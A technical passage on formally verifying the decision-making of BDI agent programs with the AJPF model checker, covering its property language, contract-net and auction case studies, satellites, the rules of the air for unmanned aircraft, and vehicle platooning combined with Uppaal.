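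To check that an agent eventually believes *g*, the checker uses an automaton for the negation, that the agent never believes *g*. This automaton has one accepting state and stays in it as long as the agent lacks the belief. Once the agent believes *g*, the automaton has no available transition and the checker turns to another path. If the program returns to an earlier state and the agent still doesn't believe *g*, the checker has found a counterexample, because the agent could repeat that loop forever.

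Checking only at the end of a cycle saves a lot of work, but the automaton misses anything that appears and disappears within a cycle. If a language let an agent adopt and drop a goal in the same cycle, an agent that did so would pass a check that it never has that goal. Bordini and his colleagues leave it to users to write properties that do not depend on these intermediate states.

### The property language

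AJPF's property language has five basic formulas, defined in the table below, where `ag` is the name of an agent and `f` is a single fact without variables. Users can combine these formulas with "not", "or", "until" and "release" (the counterpart of "until"). "Always" and "eventually" are defined using the last two. Because G stands for "goal", Dennis and her colleagues write □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually".

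| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| `B(ag,f)` | `f` follows from the agent's beliefs, by the test that its interpreter uses for guards |
| `G(ag,f)` | `f` is among the agent's goals |
| `I(ag,f)` | `f` is among the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| `A(ag,f)` | The last action that changed the environment was `f`, and the agent performed it |
| `P(f)` | `f` is a percept that is true in the environment |

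In the room-cleaning example, the agent has the goal `goto(Room)` while the top row contains ε, and it intends `goto(Room)` once the plan for the stairs has replaced that row. B is defined by the same method the agent runs to check its beliefs, so the property checker and the agent always get the same result. A language with a different notion of belief or goal can supply its own methods.

The property language does not allow nested operators, so it cannot express `B(manager, B(bidder, g))`, "the manager believes that the bidder believes *g*". Bordini and colleagues exclude them because agent programming languages typically do not implement a full logic of belief. A belief base of this kind holds facts about the world and does not represent what other agents believe, so AJPF would have no data for evaluating the inner operator. The operators are "shallow", meaning that the automaton treats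 `B(ag,f)` as a yes-or-no proposition like any other. As in the language for the cleaning robots, a belief can't contain a temporal formula either.

### Atomic sections and state matching

JPF explores the orders in which the threads of a Java program can run. Even a system with one agent has two threads, one for the agent and one for its environment, and switching between them after every few instructions produces a huge number of states that make no difference to the agent. The designers of AIL therefore marked parts of the code as atomic, and JPF does not backtrack within them. Making the start-up of the agents atomic cut typical checking times by 30 to 40 percent, because JPF repeats the start-up many times. The designers also hid the intermediate steps of the reasoning cycle, so the checker checks only the states at the ends of cycles. AJPF therefore explores fewer orderings than the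 Spin version of the cleaning robots, which let the other robot act between any two steps of a cycle.

When Bordini and his colleagues checked that a single agent eventually picks up an object, plain JPF took 7 minutes and 3 seconds and visited 11,080 states. AJPF took 4 seconds, visited 11 states and used less than half the memory.

JPF uses state matching to avoid repeated work. It records every state it reaches and backtracks when it arrives at one it has already visited. A counter of completed cycles would defeat this, because an idle agent would be in a new state after every cycle and the search would never end. AIL's designers marked such variables with an annotation that makes JPF ignore them when it compares states. They had to choose these variables carefully, because if they marked one that influences the agent's decisions, JPF would treat two different situations as the same and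 could skip a run that contains an error.

### The contract net

The contract net is a well-known protocol by which agents share out tasks. A manager announces a task, other agents make proposals, and the manager awards the contract to one of them. In the version that Dennis and her colleagues checked, the manager contacts the agents one at a time, an agent volunteers only if it can do the task, and the manager accepts the first proposal. Each agent has two plans for a goal *g*:

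```
+!g : cando(g)      <- a
+!g : not cando(g)  <- +!cfp(g)
```

An agent that can achieve *g* performs the action *a*. Otherwise it acts as manager, adopting the goal `cfp(g)` (a call for proposals) and asking another agent to respond. If the recipient can't do the task, it sends an apology. If it can, it sends a proposal, and the manager replies with an award. The recipient then adopts *g* as its own goal and performs *a*.

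For three agents and one goal, the group checked six properties:

| Property | In words | States |
|---|---|---|
| ◇`B(ag1,g)` | The manager, ag1, eventually believes *g* | 152 |
| ◇`P(g)` | *g* eventually becomes true in the environment | 106 |
| □(`G(ag2,g)` → ◇`A(ag2,g)`) | Whenever ag2 has the goal *g*, it eventually performs *g* | 281 |
| ◇(`G(ag2,g)` ∨ `G(ag3,g)`) | ag2 or ag3 eventually has the goal *g* | 79 |
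| ◇(`I(ag2,g)` ∨ `I(ag3,g)`) | ag2 or ag3 eventually intends *g* | 79 |
| □(`G(ag3,respond(g,ag1))` → ◇(`B(ag2,award(g))` ∨ `A(ag3,a)`)) | Whenever ag3 has the goal of responding to the manager, eventually ag2 believes it has the award or ag3 performs *a* | 294 |

Dennis and her colleagues conclude that the number of states depends mainly on the temporal part of the formula and hardly at all on whether it mentions beliefs, goals or actions. How the automaton works explains most of this pattern. The checker can stop exploring a path as soon as a simple "eventually" property comes true on it. One of the bidders adopts the goal early, the goal becomes true in the environment later, and the manager learns of it later still, which matches the order of the state counts (79, 106 and 152). The checker cannot stop early in this way for a property that begins with "always", because the condition might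 arise again at any point in the run.

The group also increased the number of agents to as many as six, with one or two goals for the manager to hand out. They checked that the manager eventually believes all its goals have been achieved. The number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents, as it had in the auction study.

### Auctions, coalitions and trust

In the basic auction, several agents send bids to an auctioneer, which announces the highest bidder as the winner. The property to be checked is that the agent with the highest bid eventually believes it has won. Later versions of the scenario are progressively more realistic.

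If three agents can bid 100, 150 and 200, the third should always win unless the first two pool their money and bid 250. In the coalition version, one agent contacts another before bidding, learns how much it can offer and submits the combined bid. The property to verify is that the agent that started the coalition wins. In another version, the agents first hold an ordinary auction, and a loser then proposes a coalition to an agent other than the winner. In the most elaborate version, the losing agent approaches only agents it believes it can trust. If the coalition also loses, the agent stops trusting its partner and tries someone else.

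These changes of trust are changes in the belief base, so a property can refer to them directly. Economists had already analysed auction rules in depth. Dennis and her colleagues wanted to verify the programs that implement auctions, where plans and messages can introduce errors even if the rules are sound. Each run of the checker covers a fixed number of bidders, so verifying an auction with four agents establishes nothing about one with forty, and the exponential growth rules out simply trying larger numbers.

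### Why 23,655 states took nine hours

To measure the general framework's overhead, the group rewrote the two cleaning robots in Gwendolen and checked the specification that r1 at some point intends to resume its search and believes that it is searching. AJPF visited 23,655 states and took 9 hours. The earlier checks had each visited at least ten times as many states, with Spin taking about a minute and the older translation into Java taking more than 18 hours.

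AJPF therefore spent about 1.4 seconds on each state, while Spin processed roughly 5,000 states a second. Each step between two AJPF states is a whole reasoning cycle. JPF executes all the Java code for that cycle on its own virtual machine, which is a Java program running on another virtual machine. Atomic sections reduce the number of states JPF has to store and compare, but it still has to execute the code between those states.

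AJPF took half as long as the older JPF result, but this doesn't prove that the new design is more efficient, because JPF itself had become much faster in the meantime. Dennis and her colleagues claimed only that the general approach was unlikely to be slower than the earlier one. They suggested moving some of the work, such as matching variables in plans, to the faster underlying virtual machine, but their first trials were inconclusive.

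Another remedy was to use AJPF only to construct the model. In a 2018 article, Dennis, Fisher and Webster called this two-stage verification. AJPF runs the program and produces a graph of its states, and a translator converts the graph into input for Spin or for PRISM, a model checker that can also calculate probabilities. This helps most when there are many properties to check, because AJPF on its own explores the state space again for each one. It doesn't make the first exploration any faster, because JPF still has to execute every reasoning cycle.

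*Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) summarises the published timings. PRISM was considerably faster than both AJPF and Spin and could check a wider range of properties, but the largest example had only 408 states. PRISM took 1.3 seconds on a model with 98 states, which the paper compares with about 0.14 seconds for Storm, a newer probabilistic model checker. At this size, even 1.3 seconds matters little in practice, and the examples are too small to show how the export would perform on something like the cleaning robots.

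### Whether the interpreters are faithful

Running the interpreter inside the checker removes the need to translate each agent program into a modelling language. But the AIL interpreter for GOAL is a new program, and it could contain errors from a misreading of GOAL's definition or a mistake in the Java. The project's founders had hoped to rule out such errors, and on the project's page, *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages*, they announced "automatic (and provably correct) translations" from existing agent languages.

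In 2011 Dennis and her colleagues had no such proof. They wrote that verifying the Java implementation would be a significant task beyond the scope of their work. They also acknowledged that they had implemented a variant of GOAL. In GOAL's published definition, an agent has "capabilities", which are functions that update its beliefs. The AIL version represents these capabilities as plans. The group believed that proving the two versions equivalent would not be an insurmountable amount of work, but they had not attempted it.

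The definition of GOAL also doesn't specify how an agent chooses when several of its rules apply. By default, AIL takes the first. If the interpreter keeps that default, a successful check covers only agents that choose this way, and a GOAL agent running on other software might choose differently and violate the property. A verifier could address this by making the choice nondeterministic, but the check would then have more states to explore.

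The problem is smaller when a program runs on the same interpreter in operation as in verification, which is possible because AIL also works without AJPF. Gwendolen's default semantics come from AIL's own rules, so a robot that runs Gwendolen on AIL uses the code that AJPF explored, apart from the environment model and whatever the checker leaves out when it compares states.

This question hardly arose for Jason, the best-known implementation of AgentSpeak, because support came slowly. Dennis and Farwer reported in 2008 that work on interpreters for Jason and 3APL was underway. In 2011 Dennis and her colleagues still described these interpreters as in development and listed Jason as future work. To compare the tools, they had to rewrite the cleaning robots in Gwendolen. Later accounts conflict. Yang and Holvoet's 2024 list of languages with AIL interpreters contains Gwendolen, GOAL, SAAPL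 and ORWELL (a language for agent organisations), but not AgentSpeak or 3APL. Their 2025 list includes both.

### Rival checkers

Doan, Yao and colleagues at Nottingham did produce the missing kind of proof for Jason. *Verifying Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Programs* (2014) translates agents into meta-APL, a language in which the rules for choosing plans and intentions are part of the agent program. AIL requires a language's implementer to write its reasoning cycle in Java, while in meta-APL the cycle is a short list of rules, which are much easier to compare with a published definition. Doan and colleagues proved that their translations of Jason and 3APL, including the selection rules, are correct. They then checked the translated programs with Maude, a general tool for systems defined by rewriting rules, and in preliminary experiments this took significantly less time than using AIL and AJPF.

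Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2010), in *Model checking agent programs by using the program interpreter*, built a checker on top of the existing interpreter for GOAL. The interpreter generates the next states, and the checker records which ones it has visited and follows the automaton for the property. This avoids implementing the language a second time and running it through JPF's virtual machine. The checker was faster than both AJPF and a checker in Maude on the blocks world, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks. But the comparison used one agent with no nondeterminism, and the group had validated the tool only on single agents. Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2012), in *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs*, later added property-based slicing and a technique that skips equivalent orderings of actions.

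Yi Yang and Tom Holvoet at KU Leuven designed vGOAL, a language based on GOAL, for verification. Their tool generates a graph of the program's states and passes it to NuSMV, an established model checker, or adds probabilities to the transitions and passes it to Storm. They prove that the graph and the program are bisimilar, meaning each can match every step of the other. The tool computes next states with the same code as the vGOAL interpreter, and the proof assumes that this code correctly implements the language's definition.

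They tested the tool on a warehouse system in which three mobile robots carry workpieces to a drop-off station and compete for permission to enter each location. The table gives NuSMV's times for the smallest and largest cases.

| Deliveries per robot | States | Generating the model | Checking two properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,799 | 90 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 3 | 45,743 | 6 hours 57 minutes | 24 minutes |

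Yang and Holvoet describe their process as efficient, which is true of the checking stage. But generating the largest model took most of the time, at about two states a second on a 2020 laptop. AJPF generated slightly less than one state a second about ten years earlier. The programs differ too much for a precise comparison, but a faster checker clearly does not help much when running the agent is the slow part.

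To find errors sooner, Yang and Holvoet split the largest case into eleven smaller ones, with either a single robot or one delivery per robot. These took 25 minutes in total. An error in any of them shows that the full program is faulty, but even if all eleven pass, it could still contain an error that appears only over a longer sequence of deliveries.

The following year, Yang and Holvoet found a fault that their proof had not covered, which they describe in *Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making*. The interpreter and the checker shared the code for updating a single agent but combined the agents differently. The interpreter moved to the next state as soon as one robot finished its action, whereas the checker waited for all of them to finish. Suppose two robots are moving to the same location. The first robot to ask is allowed in, and robot 1 has priority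 if both ask at once. In the checker's model, both robots always finish their moves together, so robot 1 always enters first, but in the warehouse robot 2 would enter first whenever it finished its move sooner. The checker could therefore prove a property that the running system violated.

Yang and Holvoet changed the interpreter so that the real robots wait for each other after every action. They could instead have made the checker follow every order in which the robots might finish, but this would have increased the number of states exponentially. AJPF has this exponential growth because its agents run as separate threads. To shorten the waiting, Yang and Holvoet divide long movements into several short ones, which adds states to the model. They expect this growth to be linear but have not yet tested it.

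## Unmanned aircraft and satellites: checking decisions against every sensor report

The agents in the contract net and the auctions dealt only with other programs. An agent controlling a satellite or an aircraft must also deal with fuel pressures, winds and the movements of other vehicles, which vary continuously and cannot be modelled exactly. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) uses AJPF to check only the agent's decisions, without modelling the physics. The checker gives the agent every combination of a chosen set of sensor reports. Researchers at Liverpool also used this method to check an unmanned aircraft's decisions against the rules human pilots must follow.

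### Four engines

The satellite software has four parts, which Dennis and her colleagues call engines.

| Part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical engine | Runs the sensors, valves and feedback controllers | Measures a fuel pressure of 65.3 |
| Continuous engine | Does numerical calculations on request | Works out a path to a place in the formation |
| Abstraction engine | Translates between numbers and simple facts | Turns a fall in pressure into `broken(x)` |
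| Reasoning engine | Makes the decisions, as a BDI agent in Gwendolen | Decides to switch thruster x to its other fuel line |

Suppose a fuel line bursts. The pressure drops, and the abstraction engine adds `broken(x)` to a set of beliefs that it shares with the agent. The agent selects a plan for broken thrusters and requests the action `change_line(x)`, which the abstraction engine passes to the valves as a command. If the leak has pushed the satellite off course, the agent requests a new path from the continuous engine. The agent receives only a name for the path, and passes that name to the physical engine, which executes the path.

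Engineers traditionally described such systems as hybrid automata, which combine the decisions and the equations of motion in a single model. A checker usually has to treat a hybrid automaton as a unit, and the computation required grows quickly as the decisions become more complex. Verifiers therefore often replace the decision procedure with a nondeterministic choice among all its possible outcomes. This can cause false alarms, because the checker also follows choices that the real decision procedure would reject. Dennis and colleagues instead kept the decision procedure exact and left the physical behavior unconstrained.

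### Every combination of percepts

The group's simplest vehicle is a car with adaptive cruise control. Its agent has the goal of driving at the speed limit, and two of its plans are, in simplified form:

```
+!at_speed_limit : can_accelerate
     <- accelerate; wait.
-safe : not safe & not driver_brakes
     <- brake.
```

The agent believes `can_accelerate` when it believes `safe` (the gap to the car in front is large enough) and the driver is pressing neither pedal. The trigger `-safe` means that it has just lost the belief `safe`. Checking the agent takes three steps:

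1. The verifier reads the abstraction engine's code and lists every fact it can pass to the agent. For the car these are `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`.
2. A short Java program replaces the other three engines. Whenever the agent acts, this program draws a random selection of the listed facts as the next percepts.
3. AJPF treats each random draw as a nondeterministic choice and checks the property on every branch.

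The Java program contains no speeds, distances or equations. It covers both successful and failed actions, because any sensor report may follow any action.

Each of the four facts may be present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations at every draw. After five actions there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of percepts, although AJPF can skip many of them by matching states. Assuming that the driver never presses both pedals at once leaves 12 combinations at each draw and 12⁵ = 248,832 sequences after five actions. The group did not make this assumption, because a faulty sensor might report that both pedals are pressed.

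They assumed that percepts change only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time. This removes a great many branches, but it also excludes reports that arrive while the agent is deliberating.

A verifier can also write an assumption into the property. To prove that a satellite reaches its position, Dennis and her colleagues assumed that whenever the agent executes a path, it eventually believes it has arrived. They then checked the formula "if this assumption holds, the satellite eventually believes it is in position". A run that breaks the assumption can't be a counterexample to this formula. Readers can see the assumption in the theorem, but could easily miss it in the environment's code. But a longer formula needs a larger automaton. With assumptions for all three of the satellite's thrusters, the automaton was too large to construct in a reasonable time, so the group let only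 one thruster fail.

### What the proof establishes

Dennis and her colleagues replace the usual safety property, □¬`bad`, with □B(¬`bad`), meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They also paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is slightly weaker, because an agent with no information about a danger would satisfy it. For the car, they proved a property that links an action to a belief:

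□(`A(car,accelerate)` → `B(car,safe)`)

Whatever sequence of the four percepts the agent receives, it accelerates only if it believes that the gap to the car in front is safe.

Suppose a radar fault hides a stationary lorry and the abstraction engine keeps reporting `safe`. The agent accelerates into the lorry. The formula is true throughout this run because the agent believed the gap was safe, so the proof does not rule out the accident.

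Besides the comparison with human conduct, the group had practical reasons for choosing this target. Nobody can model the real world precisely, and a proof that the car never crashes would depend on assumptions built into a simulated world, which even the modellers might overlook. Engineers already have good methods for analysing control systems. Fisher and colleagues also want to distinguish accidental from deliberate danger. If a verified agent causes harm, they call it "innocent" because its beliefs were inaccurate.

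This is a good case for checking decisions separately, but a weaker one for checking nothing else. People in the car could still be harmed even if the agent's decision wasn't at fault, and an agent that never accelerates would also satisfy the formula. The result is most useful as part of a larger argument that also covers the sensors and the agent's pursuit of its goals.

### From beliefs to facts

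A simple rescue robot illustrates such an argument. It searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble, and AJPF considers both seeing and not seeing a person at every point. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares. Dennis and her colleagues then added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are on the same square, its beliefs about its own position are correct, and the person stays still. From AJPF's result and these assumptions, an automatic theorem prover derived that the robot eventually finds the person. The derivation fails without the last assumption, because the robot and a moving person could keep missing each other.

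The same approach works for teams. A second robot lifts rubble, and the group checked each robot on its own. The checks showed that the searcher eventually sends a message if it finds someone, and that the lifter eventually believes the person is free if it receives one. If messages always arrive, these results imply that whenever the searcher finds someone, the lifter eventually believes the person is free. The checker never has to explore the two robots' combined states, whose number grew exponentially in the auctions. In a more realistic version, the lifter keeps lifting until its sensors report that the rubble is clear. That report may never come, so the group could prove only that the lifter forms an intention to free the person or already believes the person is free.

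Loos and colleagues had already analysed the car's physics with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with equations of motion. They proved that cars don't collide if each follower brakes, stays stopped, or accelerates only when the gap satisfies an inequality. The choice of acceleration is nondeterministic within those limits, so the proof covers any decision-maker that stays within them, including one whose reasoning can't be inspected.

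The formula covers only acceleration, though Dennis and her colleagues present it as showing that the agent respects these limits. The collision proof also requires a moving car to brake whenever the gap is too small. The agent has a plan for this, but a complete argument would need a second property about braking and a bound on the agent's reaction time, which AJPF doesn't measure.

### Satellites in formation

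The satellite agents are a harder test, because their programmers wrote them without verification in mind. Satellites in low Earth orbit pass over a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time, so it helps if they can handle faults on their own. The programmers had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent caused hardware failures, and in a laboratory, on physical models that they could push off course by hand.

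The abstraction engine can report 25 different facts: eight for the satellite's position, eight for the destination of a new path, three for broken thrusters and six for the fuel line each thruster is using. If these varied independently, there would be 2²⁵ (over 33.5 million) combinations at every draw. The group therefore let only a few facts or messages vary in each check and listed which ones alongside the results. The checks ran on a dual-core MacBook.

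| What AJPF proved | Facts or messages that could vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If path planning and flight succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position | 2 | 33 | 10 seconds |
| If planning succeeds, it eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 8 | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| If planning, flight and repairs to thruster x succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 4 | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
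| A follower reports that it is in position only if it believes so | 4 | 472 | 3 minutes |
| If all four followers respond, the leader eventually believes they have formed a line | 4 | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
| The leader never believes it has given two followers the same position | 4 | 1,563 | 11 minutes |
| If all four respond, a square formation eventually becomes a line | 4 | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

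The first three rows have 4, 256 and 16 combinations per draw. "Every combination of percepts" therefore covers only the percepts that the verifier could handle in the time available. The proofs about the leader also cover only messages that the other satellites' programs can send, not corrupted messages or messages from a hostile satellite.

The formulas also need checking. The group describes another property as the leader never assigning one follower to two positions. The published formula is weaker. It requires only that a follower on the left is not also in both the middle and right positions, so a follower with two of the three positions would satisfy it.

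The checks exposed faults that testing had missed. For example, the agent had no suitable plan if a thruster was reported broken after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster broke again. The programmers added plans for these cases. Fisher and colleagues report another fault, in which a satellite ordered to move elsewhere while correcting its course could end up trying to reach two places at once. All these faults depend on reports arriving in an unusual order.

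### Three rules of the air

The properties for the unmanned aircraft came from an existing standard of conduct, Britain's Rules of the Air, which runs to about 15,000 words. Webster, Fisher and colleagues formalised three of these rules in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). In the formulas below, all beliefs belong to the agent that flies the aircraft.

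| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Two aircraft that approach head-on must each turn right | □(`B(objectIsApproaching)` → `B(direction(right))`) |
| Near an aerodrome, an aircraft turns left unless told otherwise | □((`B(changeHeading)` ∧ `B(nearAerodrome)` ∧ ¬`B(toldOtherwise)`) → ¬`B(direction(right))`) |
| An aircraft must not taxi without permission | □(`B(taxiing)` → `B(taxiClearanceGiven)`) |

They chose the first two formulas partly because the two can conflict. If another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome just as the agent is due to change heading, the first formula requires a right turn and the second forbids it. Both can hold only if the agent never believes all of this at once. An earlier version of the second formula, for a simpler model in Spin, made an exception for approaching aircraft.

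Spin checked the simpler model against each rule in milliseconds. Checking the Gwendolen agent, which had 44 plans, took minutes to hours. To test the method, the group planted an error so that collision avoidance no longer took priority over navigation. The aircraft then began to turn right but turned left instead, and AJPF found the violation.

A good pilot sometimes breaks the first rule. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn to its left, and turning right would make a collision more likely. The group added plans that account for the other aircraft's apparent intention. The new agent violated the original formula, so they replaced it with three, one each for an intention to turn left, an intention to turn right and an unknown intention. The agent satisfied all three. The group needed knowledge of flying to decide whether the agent or the original formula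 was at fault, because the checker could not show which was wrong.

### Twenty-three properties and a flight simulator

The later study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, checks an agent against 23 properties. Some come from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about airmanship, the competent behaviour that the rules don't state. The agent regularly polls seven subsystems, including a fuel gauge, a route planner and a sensor for nearby aircraft. One property requires the agent to have a belief about the fuel level whenever it orders the aircraft to taxi. Another requires it to keep polling air traffic control while it runs.

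Three different rules about avoiding collisions became the same formula:

□(`B(exec,intruderAircraft)` → ◇`B(exec,flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))`)

If the agent, `exec`, believes there is an intruder, it eventually switches to an emergency phase. In that phase, the route planner steers the aircraft to the right. The 2011 formula mentioned this turn, but it is now an assumption about the planner. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted after the collision would satisfy the formula. Webster and colleagues suggest model checkers with real-time limits for rules that require prompt action.

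Arbitrary percepts are also not enough to verify a rule with a numerical limit, such as the ban on flying within 500 feet of another aircraft. With a percept such as "too close", the checker can verify the agent's response, but not the distance that results. The group therefore wrote a more detailed environment model of one encounter, in which an intruder approaches head-on and both aircraft have positions, speeds and headings. They varied the sensor's range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres in one-metre steps, and AJPF confirmed that the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet apart in all 1,001 cases.

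They then compared this model with a high-fidelity flight simulator, using a sensor range of 20,000 feet:

| Version | Smallest separation |
|---|---|
| Environment model with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| Environment model with turns of 0.83° per second | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

The unrealistic turns showed up in the simulator, and the group repeated the check successfully after the correction. The model still puts the aircraft 109 feet further apart than the simulator does, so the remaining error is on the unsafe side. It doesn't change the result for this encounter, where the margin is 320 feet even in the simulator, but it could matter in a closer one.

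A more detailed environment model can also make a check less thorough. If the sensor reports only whether an intruder is approaching, the checker can try both values and cover every decision that depends on them. In a detailed model where no aircraft approaches head-on, the sensor never reports one, so the checker never tests the plans for that case. Webster and his colleagues recommend using several environment models with different levels of detail.

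Model checking found an error that the simulated flights had missed. The agent received three fuel readings during a mission but deleted only two, so it could hold two conflicting beliefs about its fuel and approve a route it didn't have enough fuel to fly. The error had no visible effect in the simulations because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. AJPF found the violation in less than six minutes, after exploring 28 states. The correction added a single deletion to one plan. Confirming it took almost two hours and 365 states, because the checker can stop at the first violation but has to explore every path to show that there is none.

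### The case for certification

Before an aircraft can fly in civil airspace, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that it is safe. Established procedures cover the airframe and the autopilot, but the manufacturer doesn't have to certify the pilot. As Fisher and colleagues observe, a safety analysis usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. When an agent makes the pilot's decisions, the manufacturer has to justify that assumption, but an analyst can examine the agent's intentions and choices in a level of detail that is impossible with a human.

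Webster and colleagues propose to give the regulator the model checker's results, the checks with the more detailed environment and the comparison with the simulator. The aircraft could in principle run the same program that AJPF checked. But pilots also have training and a licence, and they can respond sensibly to situations that no rule mentions. The 23 properties cover only what the researchers thought to write down, and the results hold only if the sensors and the planner work as assumed. Someone would have to establish that separately or monitor it in flight. Some rules are also hard to formalise because they refer to likelihood or to another pilot's intentions.

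Webster and colleagues (2011) accepted that compliance with the rules would be only one piece of the evidence needed for certification. AJPF would also have to pass a formal assessment, known as tool qualification, before a regulator could accept its results. Newer standards for aviation software allow more use of formal methods, but in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu (2020) still found no clear path to certifying an aircraft to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots.

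## Vehicle platoons, road junctions and a planetary rover: dividing the proof between tools

AJPF could show that the aircraft's agent eventually takes avoiding action, but not that it does so in time, because AJPF does not measure time. It is also too slow to check several vehicles and their agents together. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) addresses both problems for vehicles in a convoy, or platoon. It uses AJPF to check each agent's decisions and Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, to check the timing of the whole platoon. A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks, which can represent a step that takes between 15 and 25 seconds, for example.

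### Joining a platoon

A professional driver drives the lead vehicle, and the vehicles behind it control their own speed and steering. Each follower has a Gwendolen agent that exchanges messages with the leader's agent. A vehicle joins in front of another vehicle, X, as follows:

1. Its agent asks the leader for the place.
2. The leader tells X to open a gap of about 17 metres, and sends an agreement once X has done so.
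3. The person in the joining vehicle changes lane by hand.
4. The agent switches on automatic speed control and approaches the vehicle in front.
5. At less than 20 metres, the agent switches on automatic steering and informs the leader.
6. The leader tells X to close the gap to about 5 metres.

The plan for the third step looks like this in simplified form:

```
+!joining : join_agreement & not changed_lane
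     <- speed_control(off); steering_control(off);
        change_lane; wait(changed_lane).
```

The main safety requirement is that a vehicle must not start to change lane until it has the leader's agreement. Kamali and colleagues give a simpler formula as an instance: if a follower has the goal of joining throughout a run and never believes it has an agreement, it never changes lane. A run where the follower changes lane one second before the agreement arrives would satisfy this formula. AJPF would still find the error, provided the environment model includes a matching run where the agreement never comes. The agent's choice can't depend on a message it has not yet received, so it would change lane on that run too.

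The group also proved that the agent never switches on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front, and that it eventually starts the lane change if the agreement arrives. AJPF took about 12 hours to verify the agent, with the other vehicles represented only as a source of messages.

The Uppaal model contains a leader and three followers. Each follower has one automaton for the vehicle and another for the agent, which includes the agent's messages and commands but not its beliefs and plans. Engineers supplied the durations: 20 ± 5 seconds for a lane change, and 10 ± 5 seconds each for changing the spacing and for approaching the vehicle in front. Uppaal took less than three seconds to confirm that a follower has an agreement only if X has opened the gap, that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds, and that leaving takes 30 to 50 seconds.

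The published ranges do not follow from the durations. Joining involves two changes of spacing, a lane change and an approach, which add up to 30 to 70 seconds. Leaving involves one change of spacing and a lane change, which add up to 20 to 40 seconds. Both published ranges would be right if a change of spacing took 20 ± 5 seconds, so either the text or the automaton probably contains a wrong number. Uppaal can't detect such a mistake, because the durations are part of its input.

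### What must match between the two models

AJPF proved that a follower changes lane only after it believes it has an agreement, and Uppaal proved that there is no agreement without a gap. Together, these results imply that the follower changes lane only after X has made room, which neither tool proved alone.

Kamali and colleagues justify such combinations with a theorem. Let A₁ and A₂ be two agents, V₁ and V₂ their vehicles, and C the communication between them. V₁′, V₂′ and C′ are the same components without deadlines, and A₁′ and A₂′ are the agents without beliefs and plans. The symbol ∥ means "running alongside" and ⊨ means "satisfies". Suppose that

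- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ and V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ, which AJPF checks, and
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ, which Uppaal checks.

Then the full system V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂ satisfies both the agent properties φₐ and the timing properties φₜ.

The proof takes a few lines. Removing a deadline only adds possible runs, since a message that arrives within three seconds also arrives eventually, so whatever AJPF proves without deadlines still holds with them. Timing results for the simplified agents also hold for the real ones, because the model treats an agent's deliberation as instantaneous and both therefore have the same timing.

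The argument is sound provided that the simplified agent can produce every sequence of messages and commands that the Gwendolen program can. If the program could request to leave while it was still joining and the simplified agent could not, Uppaal would never examine that case. Kamali and colleagues built this automaton by hand, wrote temporal formulas that describe its behaviour, and used AJPF to check that the program satisfies them. This check rules out any program behaviour that the formulas exclude, but the formulas may not describe the automaton completely. The group planned to have AJPF generate the automaton from the program instead. Dennis, Fisher and Webster had already done this for Spin and PRISM in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (2013), though not for a checker with clocks.

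The models of the vehicle and the radio must allow everything the real ones can do. Replacing "received within three seconds" with "eventually received" allows for late messages but not lost ones.

A message must also have the same meaning in both models. In the written procedure for leaving, the leader authorises the departure and the vehicle then increases its distance. AJPF checked that the agent never switches off automatic control without the leader's agreement, and the group explain that the leader sends this agreement only after the vehicle reports the larger distance. The check therefore covers the spacing requirement only if the leader behaves this way, which AJPF did not establish.

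Finally, no property may combine time with belief. The theorem covers "the manoeuvre ends within 90 seconds" and "the agent believes it has an agreement", but not "the agent brakes within one second of believing there is an obstacle". The platoon's requirements happened to separate into these two kinds. A deadline for the aircraft's response to an intruder would combine time and belief, so this method does not supply what the aircraft study lacked.

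The verified program also omitted the procedures for delayed communication, in which the platoon either waits out the delay or dissolves. When the group added them, AJPF could no longer verify any property. This gap is serious because a real platoon has to expect radio delays. However, AJPF checked the same program that controlled the vehicles, both in a driving simulator and on small outdoor rovers. A sequel, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), added reasoning about the stretch of road that each vehicle needs to operate safely.

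The Uppaal half of the proof does not refer to beliefs or plans, so it would apply to any decision-maker that sends only the messages and commands the automaton allows. This could include a language model if ordinary code blocked all other messages and commands, but the verifier would have to account for the language model's response time, which is not close to zero. The AJPF half would not carry over in this way because it requires a program that the checker can execute.

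### A taxi on a grid and three junction rules

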